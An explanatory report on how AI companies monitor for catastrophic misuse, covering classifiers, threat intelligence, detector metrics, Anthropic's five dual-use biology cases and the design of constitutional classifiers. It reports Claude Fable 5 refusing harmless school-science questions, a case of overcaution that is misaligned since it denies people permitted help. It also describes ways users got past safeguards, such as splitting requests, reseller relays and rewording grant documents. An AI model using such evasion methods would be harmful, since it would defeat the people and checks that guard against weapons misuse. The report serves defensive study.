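# Detecting Catastrophic Misuse of AI Systems from Platform Monitoring and Usage Data

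## How AI companies find and act on abuse

Companies that offer AI models to the public monitor how people use them. Their terms forbid uses such as fraud, malicious hacking, covert propaganda and weapons development, and the companies use software and human investigators to find customers who break those terms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish accounts of their own monitoring, but outsiders can check few of the details.

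Monitoring is one of several safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and sometimes restrict who can use a capable model. Monitoring deals with people who already have access and whom refusals may not stop.

Much of the abuse that AI companies find is familiar from the rest of the internet, such as spam, scams and networks of fake accounts. Catastrophic misuse is a much narrower category, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system towards mass-casualty or comparably severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, draws a similar boundary in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), where misuse covers only severe, large-scale scenarios such as the creation and release of a bioweapon.

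Biological weapons and highly destructive cyberattacks are the main cases because a small group could do very great harm with either, and a language model can supply some of the knowledge such a group lacks. A pathogen can keep spreading after its release, and an attacker can run the same malicious code against thousands of computers. Lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) notes that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability is a model that could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's 2025 models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer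 give the same assurance for its current models.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. A chatbot provides close to zero uplift when it repeats a paragraph from a student textbook, however alarming the topic. But it may provide a lot by finding the mistake that has stalled an experiment for a month, even though the exchange looks dull. Anthropic estimates uplift in cyber operations from the speed, scale and depth that AI adds to an attack.

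### One conversation, from flag to ban

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how a virus might adapt to a new host species and says the question is for a grant application.

Software examines the exchange first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the company's tools, including blocklists, reasoning models, hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) and classifiers. A classifier is a model that scores how well text or model activity fits a category, such as prohibited weapons content. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude, either by giving the model special instructions or by training it further for the task. Several can run at once, each detecting one type of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A high enough score flags the exchange for blocking or review. A flag is not a finding of wrongdoing,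 and the person with the grant application may be who they claim to be.

Some investigations start with information from outside the company's own platform. The one described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp, and Anthropic's investigators also monitor hacker forums and messaging platforms.

The company can act on the flag before the user sees an answer. If OpenAI's filters classify a response about biology as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review, with human review when needed. Anthropic can also steer the response by adding instructions to the text that guides the model's behaviour, and in a narrow set of cases it stops Claude from answering. The alternative is offline monitoring, which analyses conversations after the model has answered. This is too late to withhold the answer, but it allows slower and more expensive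 checks. In a risk report on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists offline monitoring and real-time classifiers as separate mitigations.

If a case reaches OpenAI's human reviewers, they look beyond the flagged message to the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without showing what the user intended. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of policy, or pass the case on for a more detailed investigation. For the grant application, a reviewer would want to know what else the user had asked for and whether the questions fitted the stated project.

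Investigators then look for other accounts, because one person may hold several. Many people may also use the same account. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in an account's activity, with typical usage, and checks its records against outside threat data. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its team tries to identify who is behind the activity "where the evidence allows".

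A ban may cover the account and any others the same user holds. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals are a poor measure of misuse, let alone dangerous misuse, because they include accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where the company does not offer Claude. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. Neither proportion gives the error rate for all bans, since most owners of banned accounts never appealed.

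Companies use what investigators learn to improve detection. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update the classifiers that look for the highest-risk actors. A ban alone may achieve little against a determined user. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind one reseller service in May 2026, the operator regained access within days.

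The last stage is to tell others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay on one AI model. Published reports can help companies connect this activity. For example, an Anthropic report on an influence operation (a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway public opinion) allowed OpenAI to link that operation to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

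AI companies also have a private channel under an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The exchange covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as advanced cyber threats (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). The forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a legislative subcommittee (Meserole, 2026), and other developers would need another way to learn of a threat.

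Reports to the police are rarer. OpenAI notifies them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. For biological misuse, OpenAI has said it may notify law enforcement "in egregious cases".

### A real case: Tumbler Ridge

A case can pass through these stages and still end in violence, as it did before a mass shooting in Canada. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it. OpenAI also considered telling the police but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent planning.

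About eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that the company had since found a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the suspect's name became public. O'Leary added that under its revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if the company found it today.

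The shooting was not catastrophic misuse in the sense used for biological weapons, and the letter does not show whether a referral would have prevented it. But the automated flag worked, and the company's difficulties were in judging how serious the risk was and recognising the same person behind a new account.

### Classifiers, usage analysis and threat intelligence

Companies use three main tools along this path, and each suits a different question.

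A classifier checks whether an exchange belongs to a prohibited category that someone has already defined. It can check every message, which no human team could do. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may get past such filters by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. It also warns that the filters may block many legitimate scientific questions.

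Aggregate usage analysis looks more broadly at what people are doing with the model, including things that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, groups and summarises large numbers of conversations so that analysts can see topics without reading each exchange. In September 2024 it helped the company find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), no single conversation broke the rules, and the abuse was visible only when analysts looked across accounts.

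A related technique, hierarchical summarisation, summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble at the account level. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues applied it to the feature that lets Claude operate a computer in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, which they presented as early research.

Threat intelligence teams investigate who is misusing the service, what methods they use and which accounts are linked to them. They examine a small number of cases and can use evidence from outside users' conversations, such as login records or a tip from another company.

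In the case of the grant application, a classifier may flag the passage about the virus. Usage analysis may show that many accounts are sending similar applications. An investigator may then find that those accounts share the same internet connection and belong to a company that resells access.

### Four measures of a detector

Any of these tools can miss something harmful (a false negative) or flag something harmless (a false positive). Anthropic has published examples of both. Its systems sometimes missed prohibited content when the user asked for a translation. They also sometimes flagged talk of combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and job seekers' own CVs, because these contain personal information.

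The table shows invented results for a detector that has screened 1,000 conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Four measures follow from it:

- **Base rate** is the share of all screened conversations that are truly harmful before any screening. Here it is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%.
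- **Recall** is the share of truly harmful conversations that the detector flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are truly harmful: 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

People often confuse the last two. This detector leaves 95% of harmless conversations unflagged, but three out of four of its flags are mistaken because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1.

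A company can estimate precision by having people review what the detector flagged. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the four harmful conversations in the "not flagged" column, which nobody was alerted to.

### How the practice developed

Most of these methods are older than chatbots. Email providers filtered spam, and banks looked for unusual payments. Social networks combined user reports with automated filters and paid moderators, and after the 2016 US election they put more effort into tracing fake accounts with political aims. AI companies adopted many of these methods. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the same combination of proactive detection and user reports.

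Some older tools carry over better than others. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from hash-matching. Hash-matching works for these files because the same ones circulate repeatedly. It doesn't work for requests for help with a pathogen, because they can be worded differently each time.

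OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024 with an account of state-affiliated users, the earliest report listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). A year later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI described itself as the first AI research lab to publish such reports. It had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks by October 2025, according to a later report with the same title (Nimmo, 2025). Nimmo judged that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models.

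Anthropic introduced Clio in December 2024 and published its first threat report in March 2025. In November 2025 it described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out cyberattacks largely on its own. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had started using AI this way.

Until September 2026, these reports had dealt with propaganda, fraud and hacking. On 10 September, the date on the PDF edition of Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company also published five case studies of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had shared such evidence about its own platform before. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called it "an incredibly nuanced situation" in an interview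 for The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The newspaper's phrase "potential plots" goes further than Anthropic, which described the users as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm.

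## What a detector can observe: content, intent and uplift

A detector may look for prohibited content, such as instructions for making a known weapon, for harmful intent, or for uplift to a capable actor, meaning someone with the skills and equipment to act on the model's help. Whether Anthropic's five biology cases count as misuse depends on which of these the detector is supposed to find, because Anthropic did not claim that the scientists involved meant harm.

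Prohibited content is easier to detect than intent or uplift because it is in the text. The company has to infer intent from what users say about themselves, what else they have asked for and where they appear to work. Uplift depends partly on what the user could have done without the model, which the conversation does not show.

### How the three come apart

Prohibited content can appear without harmful intent, as it did in the research trials described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants who used Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A classifier should flag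 conversations like these, even though nobody in the trial wanted a weapon.

To measure uplift in these trials, Anthropic needed a control group, a marking scheme and expert graders. A company monitoring its customers has no control group, so it cannot tell how far the same person would have got with a search engine or a helpful colleague. A better plan also may not lead to better laboratory work. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, and it did not treat such a small study as strong evidence either way.

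A company often knows little beyond what a user asked. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into people who asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. Scientists and defence experts apparently checked later how accurate and helpful the answers were, which is some evidence about uplift. But a question about poison could come from a murderer, a crime writer or a worried parent, and a count of users does not distinguish between them.

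Requests can also look ordinary when their purpose is illicit. In another case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, and used Claude to find intermediaries and write requests for quotes that hid the real customers. Briefings to the manager's director openly described how to get round European trade controls. Yet Anthropic found that each request seemed "individually mundane", because it concerned a price, a supplier or a tender document. Evading trade controls is very different from planning mass murder, but someone equipping a weapons laboratory could send very similar messages.

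Uplift can occur even when the user asks for nothing forbidden and means no harm, as when a model helps a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a "grey zone" of requests that are harmful or harmless depending on who is asking and for what purpose.

A classifier can also flag an exchange that involves no harmful content, harmful intent or uplift. In July 2026, users of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, shared screenshots of blocked questions about school-level science. One user asked how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly*. A notice attached to an answer about mitochondria described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now".

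Sometimes a company decides in advance to disregard intent. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that OpenAI restricts practical information about weapons for teenage users even when they show no sign of violent intent. The company then does not have to work out why a teenager is asking, but it will refuse some who have a good reason.

### The five biological cases

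All five cases involve dual-use research, whose results can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic reports that the users bypassed controls meant to block people in regions it does not serve. It banned the accounts but gave a specific reason for the ban only in the two toxin cases.

| Case | Help requested | Claude model | What the classifier did | Stated ground for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
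| Chikungunya virus | Writing a grant application, later editing research documents | Not named | Blocked the application; the later editing went ahead | None specific to the case |
| Avian influenza | Planning, data analysis and writing | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Did not prevent the work on these less protected models | None specific to the case |
| Orthopoxviruses | Writing a grant application | Opus 5 | Allowed it | None specific to the case |
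| Venom peptides | Building a database and design software | Not named | Allowed most of it | Evading regional restrictions |
| Redesigned toxins | Computational design and progress reports | Not named | Allowed most of it | Breaking the Supported Regions Policy |

In May 2026, the biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism's genes to give it a new or stronger property. Chikungunya is spread by mosquitoes and can cause severe pain for months. The proposed research concerned the virus's ability to spread and to avoid the immune system, and it could help scientists design vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians would do the research, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This was one reason Anthropic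 investigated further, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

The investigators found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Its developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for prompts Claude would refuse. After the operator regained access, Claude helped edit documents from the same chikungunya project. The classifier had stopped the original application, which described functions the altered virus would gain, but these documents emphasised the functions it had lost. Anthropic inferred from the documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

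In the avian influenza case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The project studied how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and cause severe disease beyond the airways and lungs. Its results could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher worked in a credible institutional setting, yet connected through a rented US server and used a privacy-focused email service with an automatically generated username. Anthropic does not say which of these signs, if any, first drew its attention.

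The researcher did all of this work on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, on Haiku 4.5, both from the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic argues that the classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher to settle for less help. This is plausible, but Anthropic does not describe the researcher trying a stronger model and failing, so cost or habit could also explain the choice. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited and mainly clerical. The plan was at a very early stage, though labels on the genetic data suggested that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

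The orthopoxvirus case involved a much more capable model, Opus 5. Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. A user had the model draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory, from the central hypothesis to the statistics, in about an hour. The application proposed to study genes that help the viruses suppress the immune system and to confirm that removing one of them makes the virus less harmful in mice. The classifier allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same research would also show which gene to keep if someone wanted the virus to remain harmful.

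Even a careful reader can misread research like this. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, a newsletter article about the five cases, describes the application as a plan to make orthopoxviruses better at avoiding immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of the aim Anthropic reports.

The warning signs in the orthopoxvirus case came from the account. Someone had created it with a random email address shortly before using it, and Anthropic traced the operator's logins to internet connections also used by a group of accounts it had already banned. The account was a reseller relay, which passes many customers' requests to an AI provider while hiding who the customers are. More than a dozen unrelated customers had sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days, and the grant application came from only one of them.

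In the venom case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of toxic peptides (short chains of amino acids) from several groups of venomous animals, then developed software to generate and improve such molecules. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the atlas also covered molecules that act on targets involved in paralysis. Some of the underlying toxins are export-controlled because people could use them as incapacitating agents. Anthropic learned from material shared with Claude that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. The researchers had also cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design. This shows that they knew about the issue but not what they planned to do, since a conscientious scientist might cite the same articles.

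The researcher in the toxin redesign case also worked under a national public programme and presented most of the work as medical. The projects covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. Claude helped to write the quarterly progress reports, and the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and the viral protein vague. This is the most direct evidence of concealment in any of the five conversations. However, the reports were meant for other readers, and scientists also withhold details for commercial reasons or before publication.

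None of the cases clearly combines prohibited content, harmful intent and substantial uplift. The chikungunya application contained material that the classifier was built to block, but Claude did not help to write it. Claude helped the influenza researcher over several weeks, but Anthropic judged that help to be of limited value. Opus 5 wrote much of the orthopoxvirus application, so the uplift may have been greater, but a scientist at a specialist laboratory could presumably have written one without AI. Anthropic does not estimate how much difference the model made to that application beyond speeding up the work. The evidence about intent is indirect in all five cases.

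### Why the classifier allowed the toxin research

The toxin work went ahead largely unimpeded, and Anthropic writes that this was "by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from getting information that would help them develop known biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. The two toxin researchers were specialists working on new compounds that could not spread from person to person and could become medicines.

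Drawing the boundary more widely would not have solved Anthropic's underlying problem, which is that requests with different purposes can have the same text. Suppose two researchers use the same words to ask for help redesigning a toxin, but one wants a painkiller and the other wants a weapon. A classifier gives both requests the same score, so any threshold either blocks both or allows both. Further training cannot separate them because the difference is not in the text. Anthropic therefore concludes that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" in highly technical dual-use fields.

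The same toxin can be both a weapon and a medicine. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines and muscle spasms. A rule against asking about it would affect far more doctors and patients than weapons developers.

The argument is weaker when a company can look beyond one request. Anthropic says that conversations that seem beneficial can reveal clear warning signs when investigators read them together and in context. In the chikungunya case, the military institute was one such sign. But a warning sign may justify an investigation without establishing what the user intended. After his team had investigated the case, Anthropic's Jacob Klein told The New York Times, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

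Anthropic chose the strict threshold for Fable 5. Its assessments found that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, so it launched the model with classifiers that covered biology very broadly and sent flagged questions to a less capable model. After complaints that harmless questions were being flagged, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version cut these switches to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

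The update helped people who were asking about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, because a classifier can distinguish their questions from professional research. It did much less for professional biologists. NDTV Profit notes that questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design that Anthropic considers dual-use still go to Opus 5. This gives everyone who asks such questions less uplift, without having to judge their intent. How much less is unclear, since Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour.

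*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist's guest essay on the Cremieux blog, objected to Anthropic's approach before the update. It argues that all technological development is dual-use and that this is a superficial reason for regulating AI. It also warns that safeguards like those on Fable 5 at launch would block questions about personal health and undergraduate courses, and that a history of interest in biology could plausibly be enough to trigger refusals. The update partly addressed the complaint about everyday questions. The broader objection still has some merit, because the label "dual-use" does not show how likely harm is or how much a particular answer would contribute to it.

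The classifier's focus on novices and known weapons may also become harder to defend. It makes most sense if designing new biological molecules remains work for experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that general-purpose language models can help less experienced researchers use specialised biological AI models, and that AI agents can increasingly carry out some design work on their own. If so, more people could attempt the kind of work in the two toxin cases, though they would still have to make and test whatever the software produced.

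Anthropic offers its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users, through trusted access programmes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions one such programme for biology, developed with the US government. Vetting provides information that a classifier lacks, such as who the user is and where they work.

### When researchers do not know the purpose

Even an honest user may give a misleading account of what their research is for. Anthropic compares its cases with Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation whose ultimate aim was to develop and produce biological weapons. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the overall goal. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted into an inner circle.

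A Biopreparat scientist with access to a chatbot could have answered every question about their intentions honestly and still been wrong about the purpose of their work. Their messages would have looked like a vaccine researcher's because, as far as they knew, they were doing similar work. In such a programme, the people who set the goals and combine the results have the harmful intent, and they may never use the chatbot.

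OpenAI has described something similar in an influence operation. It banned a group of Russian-origin accounts connected with a supposed research platform that targeted Latin American countries. The evidence suggested that the platform's local employees may not have known about the Russian operation behind it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI could point to a fabricated persona who appeared to control the platform. Anthropic has published no comparable evidence of a hidden organiser in its biological cases.

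The Biopreparat comparison shows that sincere researchers can serve a weapons programme, but not that these researchers were likely to be doing so. If a secret programme would also produce truthful accounts of peaceful research, nothing an innocent scientist writes to a chatbot can rule one out. The evidence to clear the scientist has to come from elsewhere, such as the institution's history and funding or a government's intelligence about the country's weapons programmes.

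Open statements of harmful intent are useful evidence, but Anthropic points out that they often suggest an unsophisticated user, because a more careful one would hide their purpose. A detector that relies on such statements will therefore tend to find the people least able to carry out an attack. Detecting them still matters, since a capable model might give them some of the ability they lack.

### How biologists and biosecurity experts responded

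Some accounts of the five cases made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* described them as examples of the company's models "being used to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who reviewed the report before its release, told The New York Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI.

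Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious. He told Gounder that all the pathogens in the report are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The involvement of a military institute does not prove much either, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz concluded that nobody could determine from the report whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and any other evidence that the country has an active programme.

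The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson takes a much harsher view in *Anthropic Park*. He argues that gain-of-function research of the kind proposed for chikungunya has no benefit for people, and that the only remaining reason to do it is to threaten or cause harm. If he is right, the content of the proposal is enough to establish the intent behind it. Many scientists would dispute the premise, and Anthropic accepts that similar research could lead to better vaccines. Wain-Hobson also found the influenza case odd because other scientists had published comparable work in 2012 and 2013, which weakens the case for large uplift.

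The two experts also disagree about what the users' secrecy means. Wain-Hobson argues that scientists sign their papers and grant proposals, so an AI company should ban anyone who will not identify themselves. He takes the quick return of the chikungunya platform as a sign of a hidden agenda. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but he thinks these scientists may simply have wanted the best tools for their careers. An anonymous expert in AI and biosecurity told Gounder that the cases are compatible with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks to get the help their US and European colleagues already have.

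The more ordinary explanation fits much of the evidence. A scientist in a region that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to get access, so hiding it reveals little about the research. The operators of the chikungunya platform, who had customers to keep, were the ones who restored it. Regional rules do not explain why the toxin researcher wanted vague progress reports, so that detail is more informative than a disguised internet connection.

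In both toxin cases, Anthropic cited its regional rules as the grounds for the bans. It could enforce those rules by establishing where the users were, without deciding whether their research was dangerous. The bans are therefore not evidence that Anthropic had detected an attempt to build a weapon. The company does not say whether it would have banned the same researchers in a country it serves.

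Anthropic's wider search has a similar limitation. The company examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes these as potentially concerning, but Anthropic wrote that most were ordinary civilian science and that some had notable dual-use potential. Because the search started from particular institutions, it cannot show whether such research is more common there than among Anthropic's other customers.

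Outsiders can do little to settle these disagreements. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and details of the biological agents and techniques. It had good reasons, since identifying scientists it does not accuse of anything could endanger them, and technical details could help someone else. Koblentz, however, would start with the names and institutions that Anthropic left out. Weber and Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report in advance, but the New York Times does not say that either of them saw the underlying conversations. Gounder notes that no US law required Anthropic to publish the cases at all.

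## Screening exchanges in real time and reviewing them later

Investigators like those who examined the five biology cases never see most conversations on an AI service. A classifier has to screen these conversations while the model is still writing, and it has to use little compute because it runs on so many exchanges.

### From written rules to a working classifier

Anthropic builds its weapons classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a version for chemical weapons. It prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them or producing them on a larger scale, but permits explanations of school chemistry and lists of common medicines. Specifying what is permitted was essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

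The team can train the classifier without real weapons requests. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. It adds harmless text from outside contractors so that the classifier learns to leave ordinary requests alone.

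This lets the team cover a new threat fairly quickly by rewriting the rules and generating new examples. But the classifier learns the company's idea of a weapons request. Generating more examples from the same rules would not have made Anthropic's classifier block the orthopoxvirus application.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One scored the user's message before the model replied. The other estimated, after each token of the reply, how likely the complete reply was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system cut the reply off. Sharma and colleagues trained the second classifier to make this prediction from the reply's opening because the system cannot take back words the user has already read.

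A low threshold catches more dangerous replies but also cuts off more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues built two systems that show this trade-off. The first, a prototype, favoured security. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, but it refused far more requests than later versions. The second, which covered chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% when the model had no classifiers. It raised refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000-hour result and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems, so quoting them together would be misleading.

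Even an accurate classifier can fail to block content if the software around it is faulty. During the test of the prototype, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Customers can also reach Claude through other companies' cloud services, where a safeguard might be missing or out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes regular checks that send the same prompts through Amazon's, Google's, and Anthropic's services to see whether all three block the same content.

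Some models do not have these classifiers. In February 2026, Anthropic listed them among the protections for its more capable models but not for weaker ones such as Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, the two that the influenza researcher used.

### Cheaper checks and fewer refusals

Neither of the two classifiers of 2025 assessed the question and the answer together, and an answer in coded language can seem harmless without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the reply in the context of the conversation. Testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design. That is about half the rate, although two is a small number to base a rate on. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

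To reduce compute, the team added a smaller classifier that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. The smaller classifier could be overcautious because its flags only triggered a second check, which users didn't notice. Together with other efficiency gains, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with using the exchange classifier alone. The smaller classifier still accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it processed every exchange.

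The next reduction in computation came from reusing the main model's activations, the large sets of internal numbers it produces as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to give a harmfulness score. This takes almost no extra computation because the activations already exist. A single odd word can produce a very high score, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on its average score over a run of consecutive tokens. They also adjusted the training so that the probe could give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful reply.

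In the final system, a probe screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a combination of a probe and a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers in the 2025 design, so the reduction from that design is probably closer to 27 times.

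When the team ran the final system in the background, it flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about 500 of every million requests. The 2025 rate would mean roughly 3,800 extra refusals per million. The comparison is approximate because the 2025 figure comes from a classifier for chemical weapons alone, while the later work also covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons. The flag rate also does not measure how many dangerous requests the system missed.

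A low rate won't necessarily last, because it depends on the rules as much as on the technology. The blocked question about caterpillars came six months later, under Fable 5's broader rules.

### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also uses a cheap check to decide which exchanges need an expensive one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the arrangement for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. (A system card is the document in which a developer sets out a model's safety tests and safeguards.)

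The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content is about biology. A question about pollination and a question about anthrax should both go on to the second stage, where a reasoning model compares the response with three categories:

- **Biological weaponisation** is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting round the screening of DNA orders.
- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would make a real difference to designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
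- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general explanation that would not directly enable someone to do laboratory work.

The reasoning monitor has to separate the first two categories from all other biology. The system applies both stages to the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer.

OpenAI tested the two stages separately, on very different material:

| Stage | What it had to find | Test set | Recall | Precision |
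|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Anything about biology | Examples representing ordinary traffic, with synthetic labels | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponisation or high-risk dual-use content | Difficult examples that biology experts had labelled by hand | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to give a recall of at least 95%. About a quarter of the exchanges it passed on in the test had nothing to do with biology, but these mistakes only waste some computation. The 4% of biology-related exchanges it missed are more worrying, because the reasoning monitor never examines what the topic classifier doesn't pass on.

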